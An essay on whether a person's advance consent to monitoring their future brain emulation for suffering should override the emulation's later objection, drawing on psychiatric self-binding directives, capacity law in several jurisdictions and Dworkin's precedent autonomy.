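# Prior consent to monitoring an uploaded mind: Ulysses contracts, advance directives and the right to revoke

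## What is consent in advance to monitoring an uploaded mind?

Consent in advance to monitoring an uploaded mind is permission that a living person gives, before a scan of their brain, for others to inspect the mind that a computer later runs from that scan. The running model is called a whole-brain emulation, or emulation, and making one is popularly called mind uploading. The inspectors would carry out welfare monitoring, which means reading the emulation's simulated neural states to find out whether it is suffering. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody has had to honour or break such a permission. But medicine has long used documents in which people decide how others should treat them later, including some that tell doctors to go ahead even if the signer protests at the time. Consent before a scan would take a similar form and share many of the same difficulties.

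### Directives and the mast

An advance directive is a document in which a person who can decide about their treatment does so for a later time, when they may no longer be able to. The familiar kind concerns the end of life. Someone with early dementia, for example, writes that doctors should not keep them alive on a ventilator, or names a daughter to make such decisions. The document has no effect while the signer can still decide, and by the time it applies, the signer is often unable to dispute it, for instance because they are unconscious.

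A psychiatric advance directive does the same for a mental health crisis. A person with bipolar disorder might record which drug helped last time, which one made things worse, and who should look after the children. Signers have often been through such a crisis before and expect to recover again. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) treats bipolar disorder as the standard case of "fluctuating capacity", in which periods of sound judgement alternate with periods without it. The German study drew on 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers. A signer in crisis is also awake and talking, and may flatly reject what they asked for in the directive.

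A self-binding directive anticipates that rejection. It is a psychiatric advance directive with an override clause, under which others should disregard the signer's later objections, and a trigger that brings the clause into force, such as several nights without sleep together with reckless spending. According to Potthoff and colleagues, it differs from other directives because the signer agrees beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke the agreement in the circumstances for which they wrote it. A patient can draw up an ordinary psychiatric directive alone, but a representative of the treatment team also signs a self-binding one. Dutch law explicitly provides for self-binding directives, but German law did not at the time of the study. One interviewee with bipolar disorder expected compulsory treatment to feel different in retrospect if they had chosen it earlier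 with a clear head, and thought of Ulysses letting himself be tied down.

This is why such a directive is also called a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he asks to be let go. He does ask, and they obey the earlier order. Once the ship is out of earshot they untie him, and he does not object to what they did. A psychiatric directive follows this pattern as closely as it can, since the crisis usually passes and the signer can then say whether the team did right.

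All of these documents depend on decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians commonly divide it into four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to one's own situation, reasoning about the options in light of what one cares about, and expressing a choice. A patient can have some of these without the others. A man in a manic episode may be able to explain what mania does to people's judgement but deny that it is affecting his, which is a failure of appreciation. Capacity can also vary between decisions and over time. The same man may be able to choose a lawyer on Monday but not decide about his medication, and be able to decide about both a fortnight later. A foolish choice does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. Assessors can wrongly judge capacity to be present or absent, and the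 people Potthoff and colleagues interviewed wanted more than one psychiatrist to make the judgement.

### From a brain to a running emulation

*Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, raises many of the moral questions about emulations, both animal and human. Sandberg, who was then at Oxford, trained as a computational neuroscientist. The paper defines a brain emulation as a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, that is so faithful that when it runs it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. Chomanski quotes this definition in full in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022).

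An emulation differs from a good imitation in its causal structure. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory from the trace the brain had laid down or report that there was none. The report calls the diary model a simulation because it matches outputs without reproducing the process behind them. If a program matches only what a person would say, its inner workings may have no relation to what hurts that person, so a welfare monitor can't rely on knowledge of human brains to detect harm.

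To make an emulation, researchers would first record as much of the living person's brain activity as they can, because a wiring diagram alone does not determine how strongly or how fast neurons respond. They would then scan the brain. To image single synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to one another) with current methods, technicians chemically preserve the brain, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron through the images, and people would correct its mistakes. Modellers would next write equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them until the model reproduced the recorded activity. Finally, a computer would run the model, preferably connected to a real or virtual body that supplies sensation and carries out movement.

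A scan of this kind is destructive and leaves no living brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which drew on an interview with Sandberg about his paper, reported his view that making a human emulation would most likely involve destroying the original brain. It likened the act to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A non-destructive scan would leave the original person alive beside the emulation, but no existing technique is close to making one possible. Electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue, and mapping every synapse of a living human brain is not currently realistic, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, an account of a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick.

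The type of scan determines who can still be asked about the consent. After a non-destructive scan, the signer can still explain the directive or regret it, and both the signer and the emulation have a claim to speak for the person who signed. Sandberg wondered in the same interview whether a contract would apply to both when one of its parties has been copied. After a destructive scan, only the document and the emulation remain. Whether the emulation is the signer is a separate question. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), a book chapter on invasive and non-invasive methods, argues that any claim that a procedure preserves identity needs its own justification, whatever the procedure does to the brain.

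The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute, estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose whole adult brain has been mapped synapse by synapse, and the 2024 map of a female has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what was measured from what was assumed. The map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it. A 2024 model from Berkeley, which turned such a map into a working network, used the same firing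 threshold and time constants for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell. The largest human sample mapped is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey of brain models. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at that resolution, or recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm that has 302. The survey, which had a contributor from the Allen Institute, scored existing models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. It did not cover consciousness, and no experiment has shown that any such model feels anything.

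### Why read the states at all?

Asking an emulation whether it is suffering might not work, because it might be unable to answer. Sandberg warned in the Live Science interview that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. Damage to the speech circuits, or a bad connection between the model and its virtual mouth, could leave a mind in pain with no way to say so. It also would not grow pale or sweat unless someone had simulated those responses.

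An emulation might also have reasons to keep quiet about its suffering. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, observes that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's data and mental states. An emulation that knows this may tell its operators whatever keeps it running. An operator could also edit it so that it stopped complaining but still suffered, and this would look like a cure from the outside. Chomanski reviews a broader worry in the literature on artificial consciousness that researchers might unknowingly create suffering on a very large scale and so do nothing to stop it.

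Reading an emulation's state directly does not require its cooperation. Every simulated voltage is a number in a computer's memory, and software could in principle log all of them at each step, which is far more than anyone can do with a living brain. To draw conclusions about welfare from this log, a monitor would look for patterns resembling those that accompany pain or fear in human brains. Ideally, the comparison would include recordings from the signer's own brain, made while the signer could still say how each moment felt. The inference depends on how faithfully the emulation reproduces the brain, and it assumes that a pattern that accompanies pain in tissue also does so in software.

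Sandberg saw no easy way to prove that assumption. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as recommending that we assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He also told Live Science that philosophically useful evidence might begin to arrive once there was a human emulation to ask whether it felt conscious and whether it was in pain. That seems right, and it means that monitoring can't fully replace the emulation's own reports. A monitor needs them to learn what the readings mean, at least when there is good reason to trust those reports.

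In the same 2014 paper, Sandberg calls for strict privacy protection for emulations. In the passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposes that emulated persons have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and suggests that encryption and tamper-resistant machines could help. Such privacy conflicts with his advice to take the possibility of suffering seriously, because someone has to observe an emulation to detect its suffering. The severity of the conflict depends a good deal on how much the monitor can see.

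### Three depths of reading

The shallowest form of monitoring gives the monitor only a summary distress score. Software examines the neural states and reports a single number, perhaps hourly, with an alarm above some threshold. The monitor learns that something is wrong but not what, because physical pain, panic and grief might all score 80 out of 100.

At the middle depth, the monitor sees states related to emotion, such as fear, grief, shame and pain, along with their strength and how they change over time. This is far more useful for deciding what to do, because a fault in the simulated body calls for a different response from loneliness. It can also reveal information about other people. For example, a monitor who knows that the emulation's brother visited at three o'clock and sees shame rise at five past has learned something about the brother.

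The deepest form of monitoring reads the content of thoughts and memories, such as what the emulation fears, whom it is grieving for and what it has decided not to mention. Interpreting content would probably be much harder than scoring distress, and no one knows how reliably it could be done for an emulation. A monitor might still want to know the content, because some distress can be understood only by knowing what it is about.

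These depths describe what reaches the monitor. The computer itself holds everything in all three cases, because software has to process the neural states to produce even a single score. A promise to release only the score therefore depends on the software and the people who control it, and somebody has to be able to check that it is kept.

### Ana's directive

Ana, a hypothetical patient, is terminally ill and has arranged a destructive scan. She fears that her emulation may be in agony and unable to say so, or may have learned to say the opposite. While she still has capacity, she signs a directive allowing an independent monitor, with no stake in the company that will run the emulation, to read its emotional states. This is the middle depth of monitoring, and the monitor may not read the content of the emulation's thoughts. Because she suspects that an emulation under pressure might ask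 for the monitoring to stop, she adds an override clause saying that later objections are to be ignored. The clause has no trigger, so it applies from the moment the emulation starts running, unlike a psychiatric patient's override clause, which takes effect only in a crisis.

Ana dies, and the scan and the modelling succeed. Three months after the emulation starts running, it objects to being monitored. It remembers signing the directive. It says that it is not in distress, that having a stranger follow its moods is humiliating, and that it wants the readings to end. The monitor has a signed instruction that covers this situation.

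It is unclear whether Ana's consent was valid, even though she had capacity and no one pressured her. She was agreeing to something no one had undergone, on behalf of a mind that may or may not be hers. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could contract for the protection of their emulated lives before the procedure. Ana's directive is close to such a contract, with an override clause added. If emulations are new persons, he thinks building one imposes vulnerability on someone who had no chance to accept or refuse it, and Ana would then have consented to the monitoring of someone else.

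The other question is whether the emulation can revoke the consent. A valid signature does not settle this, because patients who validly consent to treatment can still withdraw that consent later. Ana tried to give up that freedom in advance, as Ulysses did. But his crew could expect to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, while her directive sets no point at which the monitoring must stop.

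## How do psychiatric self-binding directives work in practice?

A psychiatric self-binding directive normally has a trigger and an end date, and Ana's has neither. In most versions, a clinician must also find that the signer has lost decision-making capacity before anyone can override their current wishes. Much of the debate about these directives is over details like these.

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a man with bipolar disorder who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, thieves emptied his flat and stole his car. His family usually recognises the start of an episode and often tells his clinical team, but at that stage he refuses treatment and seems to have things under control, so he falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment. As he puts it, "they'll leave me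 on the street, to get worse and worse". Although he hates being detained, for three years he has asked, when well, for staff to detain him as soon as an episode begins. When Gergel and Owen wrote, English law gave him no way to make that request binding. They propose a procedure that would make it binding. The laws of the Netherlands, Ontario and Washington State already contain versions of some of its steps.

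### From drafting to discharge

P would write his directive while well, with a clinician who knows his history. Gergel and Owen insist on the clinician because the directive has to request treatment that earlier episodes have shown to be suitable. They also argue that P's consent is better informed than most, since he has lived through both the illness and the treatment, which Ana could not have done. P may feel pressured when working with a clinician, because he knows that his team may be able to detain him anyway. Gergel and Owen accept this risk, but they would rather not give relatives a formal role, since relatives can also apply pressure and may get caught up in P's manic thinking. Potthoff and colleagues' interviewees in Germany were more willing to involve family and friends, provided the patient wanted their help, and the patients among them wanted to choose the professional themselves.

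The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), a chapter of the state's code, limits outside pressure on people who sign directives. A signer needs either a notary or two adult witnesses who know them personally. A witness can't be a relative, a partner, a clinician involved in the signer's care at the time, or anyone who would profit from the treatment. Insurers and hospitals may not require a directive as a condition of coverage or care.

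Some laws also require someone to confirm that the signer has capacity. The current Dutch law is the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), or Compulsory Mental Health Care Act. The health lawyer Slabbers explains in a guide to the Act, *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, that an independent psychiatrist must establish that the signer can reasonably weigh their own interests. In Ontario, a self-binding directive takes the form of a power of attorney for personal care, which names someone (the "attorney", who need not be a lawyer) to make decisions about the signer's care. Section 50 of the *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* allows the signer to add provisions on the use of force, but these take effect only if an assessor examines the signer within 30 days after the signing and certifies that they are capable and can understand what they have agreed to. Washington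 presumes that an adult has capacity. Potthoff and colleagues' interviewees worried less about this stage than about later ones, because people usually write a directive when they are not in crisis.

P then lists the behaviour that marks the start of an episode, including fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Plenty of healthy people do some of these things, so he could require several signs to appear together, though even that may not be enough. Under an earlier Dutch law, one woman's directive authorised six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment if at least two of eight signs appeared, and the signs included inviting people to dinner and buying presents. She could have done both before Christmas while well, and Gergel and Owen object that such signs overlap with normal behaviour.

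In their own proposal, when enough of the signs appear, the team offers P the treatment named in his directive. If he refuses, the team immediately has his capacity assessed, and it can compel treatment only if he is found to have lost capacity. The older Dutch scheme appears to have skipped this assessment. Washington's standard form lets signers choose whether the directive takes effect at once, when they lose capacity, or when particular symptoms or circumstances arise. Whichever they choose, a hospital can't admit a signer who refuses admission unless it finds them incapacitated.

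The override clause can be narrow or broad. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capacity-sensitive directives, which override only refusals made without capacity, from capacity-insensitive ones, which also override refusals made with capacity. P's would be capacity-sensitive. In Ontario, a clause can authorise the attorney and people under the attorney's direction to use necessary and reasonable force to have the signer assessed, take them to a place of treatment, and detain and restrain them there. The signer can also waive the right to ask the province's Consent and Capacity Board to review a finding of incapacity. This waiver is significant because the finding allows others to start deciding for the signer.

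Washington requires two professionals to make such a finding. At least one must be a psychiatrist, psychologist or similar specialist, and at least one must examine the signer in person. The signer may ask for a court to decide instead. The professionals have 48 hours to decide, and during that time nobody may treat the signer without the signer's present consent unless another law permits it. German interviewees also wanted two professionals, along with someone close to the patient, to confirm the early signs. One professional there worried that a relative might claim during a family quarrel that the directive now applied.

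Timing is harder to get right than the number of assessors. P wants treatment early, because by the time he is obviously incapable he may have lost his belongings again. But the earlier staff act, the more likely he is to still have capacity, in which case a capacity-sensitive directive gives them no power over him. Gergel and Owen suggest that assessors compare P's behaviour with his own list of signs, which could reveal a loss of capacity that a stranger would miss. They cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, and report that assessors agree well with one another in places where mania is common. These findings are reassuring about patients already ill enough for hospital, but they are much weaker evidence about the first days of an episode, when P still seems in control. Gergel and Owen themselves want better assessment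 tools for the milder states before and after full mania.

In Washington, a directive can keep the signer in hospital for at most 14 days in any 21-day period. Staff must reassess the signer's capacity within 120 hours, or sooner if it seems to have returned, and the signer can ask a court directly for release. According to Gergel and Owen, people with mania often regain capacity in about a month, so the 14 days may well run out first. Staff must then release the signer unless ordinary involuntary commitment law allows them to continue the detention.

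Washington also requires staff to discharge a signer who asks to be discharged and acts on the wish, for instance by heading for the door. Staff may not restrain the signer, even if the signer chose to make the directive irrevocable. So although a directive can get an unwilling person admitted, again only the commitment law can keep them there if they try to leave.

P's proposed directive would work through compulsory detention. A tribunal or court would oversee the detention in the usual way and check that staff respect what he wrote. He could describe the signs of recovery that should end his treatment, which would guide the tribunal without binding it. Gergel and Owen also want staff to be held accountable for ignoring a directive. Once P has capacity again, he can rewrite or cancel his directive. In Washington, if a signer with capacity accepts a different drug from the one in the directive,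 that provision is set aside but not revoked.

### Revocation in four places

The table shows whether a signer can take back a directive in each place.

| Place | Signer with capacity | Signer without capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | May change or withdraw the declaration | May not |
| Ontario | May revoke in writing, with an assessor's recent finding of capacity | May not |
| Washington State | May revoke by any clear written statement | May revoke only if they chose that option when signing |
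| England and Wales | May withdraw an advance refusal of treatment or change an advance choice document | Has no override clause to revoke; staff consider present wishes together with earlier ones |

The Dutch rule is the plainest. According to Slabbers, signers who have capacity at the time can change or withdraw the declaration before it expires. After the first evaluation of the Act, the Dutch government drafted a bill to strengthen patients' legal position and make the law easier to carry out. The government's marked-up text of the Act keeps the self-binding declaration.

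Ontario makes revocation harder than signing. Ordinarily, anyone capable of giving a power of attorney for personal care is also capable of revoking it. The standard is fairly low. They must be able to understand whether the proposed attorney cares about their welfare, and appreciate that they may need that person to decide for them. Once the special provisions on force are in effect, the signer needs a statement from an assessor who has examined them within the previous 30 days and found them capable of personal care. To meet this standard, the signer must be able to understand information about matters such as their own health care, shelter and safety, and appreciate the consequences of their decisions. The revocation also needs two witnesses.

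If the signer asks for an assessment, the attorney has to help arrange it unless someone has already assessed the signer in the past six months. A signer who was last assessed four months ago could therefore be stuck, because that assessment is too old to support a revocation and the attorney doesn't have to help arrange a new one.

In Washington, by contrast, a signer counts as having capacity until the professionals or a court find otherwise, and also if nobody completes the assessment in time. A capable person who can't get an assessor remains bound in Ontario, whereas the same delay would free them in Washington.

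Washington also requires every signer to state whether they want to be able to revoke the directive while incapacitated. The legislature's reason was that people with mental illness or addiction differ on this. Research on ordinary psychiatric directives suggests they do, though most seem to prefer being bound. *Mental Health Service Users’ Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a systematic review, found ten studies on the question. Patients preferred directives they could not revoke while incapacitated in seven studies, were ambivalent in two, and preferred to keep the power to revoke in one.

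England and Wales have nothing equivalent to P's proposed directive. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse a treatment in advance and withdraw the refusal at any time while they have capacity, without putting it in writing. This is little use to P, who wants to request treatment. The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government is bringing into force in stages, provides for advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record their wishes and decisions about care in a future crisis. Health bodies will have to tell people about these documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to take the contents into account. P could write that he wants staff to detain him when the bible-bashing starts. His document would be good evidence of what he wants, but staff could still detain him only if he met the ordinary legal criteria, and his objections at the time would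 count as wishes too.

In all four places, a signer whose capacity is established can end a directive by properly revoking it. Ana's override clause is meant to defeat every later objection, including those made with capacity, so it goes further than any of these laws would allow in a psychiatric patient's directive.

### Hargrave and the disability convention

The best-known American case on psychiatric directives concerned a refusal of treatment. In 1999 Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman diagnosed with schizophrenia, signed a power of attorney for health care that refused psychiatric medication. A 1998 Vermont law allowed staff to ask a court to override such a document if the patient was under civil commitment and had not improved significantly after 45 days of care that followed it. Hargrave sued, and in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) a federal appeals court ruled that the override procedure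 discriminated on the basis of disability by singling out people with mental illness, which violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act. The court rejected Vermont's argument that committed patients were dangerous, because some were a danger only to themselves and so did not meet the legal test of a direct threat to others.

The ruling protects an earlier decision against the state, but it does not settle whether such a decision can override the signer's own later objection, since Hargrave was not asking anyone to treat her against her will. The court's decisions also bind only federal courts in Vermont, New York and Connecticut. In Washington, if a court commits a signer, staff may still disregard any part of the directive they judge inconsistent with the purpose of the commitment, and the rest becomes advisory.

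A more fundamental objection comes from the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) summarises the committee's position in its first General Comment, on equal recognition before the law. The committee regards mental capacity as a "highly controversial" concept that depends on social and political context, and it considers it discriminatory to deny people legal capacity because their decision-making is impaired. It therefore wants to abolish capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. It also supports everyone's right to plan in advance, but these positions are hard to combine in a self-binding directive. Staff couldn't know when a capacity-sensitive directive should start to apply if they weren't allowed to assess P's capacity,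 and the directive couldn't authorise them to treat him against his will.

Gergel and Owen reply by distinguishing two meanings of "capacity". They use "legal capacity" to mean a person's standing to hold rights equally with others. P keeps this standing throughout a manic episode, including his right to the law's protection while staff detain him, but he temporarily loses the ability to make decisions about his treatment. Gergel, Das and colleagues add that a directive can be a way to exercise legal capacity, and that many patients want this option. One person they surveyed, who already gave staff such permission, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

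I find that reply more persuasive against a total ban than against the charge of discrimination.

A ban in the name of P's autonomy would take away something he has been requesting for years. But when staff enforce his directive, they still detain a man with a mental disorder who is telling them to stop. A law that offers self-binding only to psychiatric patients also treats them differently from everyone else. A fairer law might offer the same directive to anyone who expects to lose capacity temporarily, whatever the cause. That would not satisfy the committee, which rejects the capacity test itself. Whether P's earlier decision deserves priority over his later one is a separate philosophical question.

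### What patients and professionals think

The survey by Gergel, Das and colleagues is the largest study of patients' views. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 people (5.6 percent), including carers, completed it. Of the 932 patients who gave usable answers, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it.

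The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these patients gave in their own words. Of the 463 who supported self-binding directives, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk, although academics usually justify these directives by the harm they prevent. Many respondents described a clear shift between being well and being ill, which the researchers take as evidence against the fear that staff would step in while patients still had capacity. That conclusion seems hasty, because people looking back on a severe episode may remember a sharp break that nobody could have identified at the time, and Gergel and Owen describe the onset of mania as usually gradual.

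Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 thought their decisions during a crisis could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression. Another had a controlling family and found a permanent commitment daunting. About half of this group raised practical problems, such as someone changing their mind without the document being updated.

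The sample was not representative. Most of the 565 respondents were white British women, many were well educated, and the researchers could not check anyone's diagnosis. People interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question's wording may also have made agreement easier. It was about people wanting their care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, and it did not mention force or detention, so a respondent could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay at home. Most supporters had never been detained, although 36 percent had, compared with 25 percent of those who rejected the idea.

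Potthoff and colleagues ran a much smaller but more searching study in Germany, interviewing six patients, six relatives and five professionals and holding a group discussion with five researchers. Patients and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even if it was involuntary, but were more critical of forced medication. One patient, whose colleagues had tried and failed to have a guardian appointed during a manic episode, wished they had succeeded. All the groups feared that a lower threshold for compulsion could lead to more of it. The researchers in the group discussion also worried that staff might follow old instructions without thinking, for example by giving a drug that was used before to a patient whose liver results had since changed. German law had no provision for self-binding directives, so none of the participants had used one under such a law.

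Stephenson and colleagues searched nine databases for academic articles on self-binding directives up to March 2022 and found 50, the earliest from 1981. The most common argument in favour was that the directives increase autonomy, which appeared in 38 articles, and the most common argument against was that they reduce it, which appeared in 26. The reviewers counted a reason whenever an article mentioned it, even if its author disagreed, so these numbers do not measure support for each argument. The reviewers also point out that some objections apply only to capacity-insensitive directives, and many articles do not make clear which kind they mean. Only seven of the 50 articles contained empirical evidence, and only one included a full clinical case study.

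### The missing outcomes

None of this research followed a group of patients whose directives staff had enforced, so it can't show whether early compulsory treatment shortens episodes, saves people's homes and relationships, or prevents suicides. It also can't show how often staff act on a false alarm. No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have filled this gap.

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but Gergel and Owen reported in 2015 that very few people had used them, which they blamed on complicated legal safeguards. Stephenson and colleagues found the same complaint in later work, with legal authorisation sometimes taking so long that the directive was useless in a crisis. Ordinary psychiatric directives have related problems. *Mental Health Service Users' Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives* lists 25 studies in which patients raised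 the problem of directives not being followed, and ten in which they raised the problem of directives being unavailable during a crisis. A patient who signs a self-binding directive may be more likely to have it ignored than to be wrongly held to it.

Trials of ordinary directives and crisis plans can't simply replace the missing evidence. Stephenson and colleagues note that these trials have mainly measured whether patients avoid admission, whereas patients use a self-binding directive to request it. By that measure, P's early detention would count as a failure even if it worked as he had hoped. A useful trial would compare the total time patients spend in hospital and the damage each episode does. Researchers would also ask signers after they recover whether they would sign again and whether staff acted at the right moment. In some earlier research, a substantial proportion of patients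 later considered their involuntary treatment justified, but they had not requested it in advance.

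## Why should an earlier decision outrank a later objection?

When someone gives two conflicting instructions, other people normally follow the later one. A customer who orders soup and then asks for salad gets salad. P and Ana both want the earlier instruction followed instead, so each needs a reason why it should take priority.

### Self-command

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "self-command" for the ways people stop themselves from doing what they expect to want later. A smoker might throw out the cigarettes, or a saver might put money in a Christmas account that penalises early withdrawals. The philosopher Jon Elster, who took Ulysses as his model, linked such behaviour to weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Gergel and Owen mention one of his examples, a lecherous academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and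 flirt less.

The academic can still drink if he insists. Schelling also discussed people who ask someone else to hold them to a decision, such as a woman who tells her obstetrician before labour to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it. If she begs, the obstetrician has conflicting instructions from the same patient. Calling her weak-willed doesn't settle which to follow, because adults are generally free to be weak-willed, for example by smoking when they wish they didn't.

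Gergel and Owen think weakness of will is a misleading model for mania. At the party, the academic wants to flirt but also wants to behave, and the sight of his wife may tip the balance. P feels no such conflict during an episode. He gives away his possessions without any inhibition that others could appeal to, and he believes everyone else is wrong about the diagnosis. Anyone who argues for overriding him has to show that his refusal lacks authority even though he means it wholeheartedly.

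### The argument for precedent autonomy

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who gave the name "precedent autonomy" to the authority of earlier competent decisions. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, applied it to people who decide in advance how others should treat them if they develop dementia. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

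1. Competent people have a right to shape their lives by their own values, even when others could choose better for them.
2. The life they may shape includes any later period in which they have lost the ability to do so.
3. A decision made under this right stands until the person uses the same ability to change it.
4. A person who objects after losing that ability has not changed the decision.
5. Others should therefore follow the earlier decision, even though the person now objects.

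Dworkin considers two justifications for the right to make bad choices. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests better than anyone else. This gives little support to a directive about dementia, since people are poor judges of what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. It gives more support to P, who has been through many episodes. But Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because autonomy also protects choices that people themselves consider bad for them, such as refusing treatment so that someone else can have it.

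Dworkin prefers an integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people live by their own character and convictions. Planning for dementia is part of this, because someone who dreads being kept alive with it may think those years would spoil their life as a whole. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, objects that illness, family tragedies and world events upset the stories people plan for themselves, and that people stop caring about things once central to them. That is a good reason to keep directives flexible and up to date, but it is less damaging to the right itself, because Dworkin never assumes that people achieve a coherent life. He says they are entitled to try, and that some will largely waste the chance.

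Extending this right over a later period of incapacity assumes that the person who signed still exists. Dworkin believes that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes another objection, which applies even if identity survives. A decision made for a patient now can affect only the present and the future, so it is unclear why interests that the patient had only in the past should count. Dworkin could answer that the patient's wish was about a whole life, part of which is still to come.

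Dworkin varies a single case to test the idea that a decision stands until its maker competently changes it. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a document forbidding doctors to give him blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness. He is now dying but still competent, and he pleads for blood. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him. This could be because only present wishes count and the plea shows that his have changed, or because he has exercised his autonomy again and cancelled the earlier decision.

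These explanations give different results if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him. He wants the blood, so if only present wishes counted, giving it to him would not violate his autonomy. But suppose he will recover his senses and be appalled, because he considers a transfusion much worse than death. Dworkin thinks the doctors would then have violated his autonomy, so on his view, pleading for the blood while deranged can't cancel the decision the patient made when he was competent.

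This conclusion depends on whether the man was competent when he pleaded for blood. If he were competent when he pleaded but certain to be appalled tomorrow, Dworkin would give him the blood. Later regret matters only as confirmation that the man had not changed his mind while he was competent.

The argument relies on readers sharing these reactions, and someone who would never withhold blood from a man begging for it may not share them. Dworkin concedes that we may be unable to refuse such a plea, or may have other good reasons to grant it. He insists only that granting it goes against the patient's autonomy.

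Dworkin's conclusion also requires an actual earlier decision about the circumstances that have arisen, so a family's belief that an active man would not have wanted to live without exercise is not enough. It does not support overriding a competent objection, even if the signer solemnly asked for that. If Ana's emulation is Ana and still has the relevant ability, Dworkin's argument favours the objection over the directive.

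Whether the earlier decision should outrank the objection therefore depends largely on which ability the objector has lost. Clinicians and courts ask whether someone can make a particular decision. Dworkin asks about a more general ability to see individual decisions as part of a life with its own values. He thinks people with mild dementia keep their right to autonomy if their choices are reasonably stable and in character. On his account, a patient may lack capacity for one complicated medical decision without losing the authority to overrule an old directive.

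### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. He called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, Dworkin's view implies that her doctors should let her die.

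Dworkin denies the apparent conflict here between respect for autonomy and kindness. Carter explains that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. People have experiential interests in things they do because they like the experience, as Margo likes painting. They have critical interests in things that make their lives genuinely better, such as doing work they are proud of, and these interests reflect a judgement about what shape their lives should take. Margo can no longer make such judgements, but Dworkin thinks she still has critical interests, because they concern her whole life, and that the directive records her last opinion about them. On his view, letting her die would therefore serve her interests as well as respect her autonomy.

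The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies by appealing to patients' present interests. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Advance Care Planning*, she also warns that such directives may discriminate against the later self. In a talk reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she said that signers "may not envision how they would experience their lives with dementia". Margo, for instance, might have dreaded a condition she turned out to enjoy.

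*Remaining True to Ourselves* takes the appeal to present interests too far when it dismisses as nonsense the claim that dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. If a care worker filmed Margo in the bath to amuse his friends, most people would think he had wronged her, even if she never knew or minded. Others should still give some weight to what she used to care about. But following her directive would take away everything she now enjoys for the sake of a judgement she no longer remembers making, and Dresser's more modest position seems right about that.

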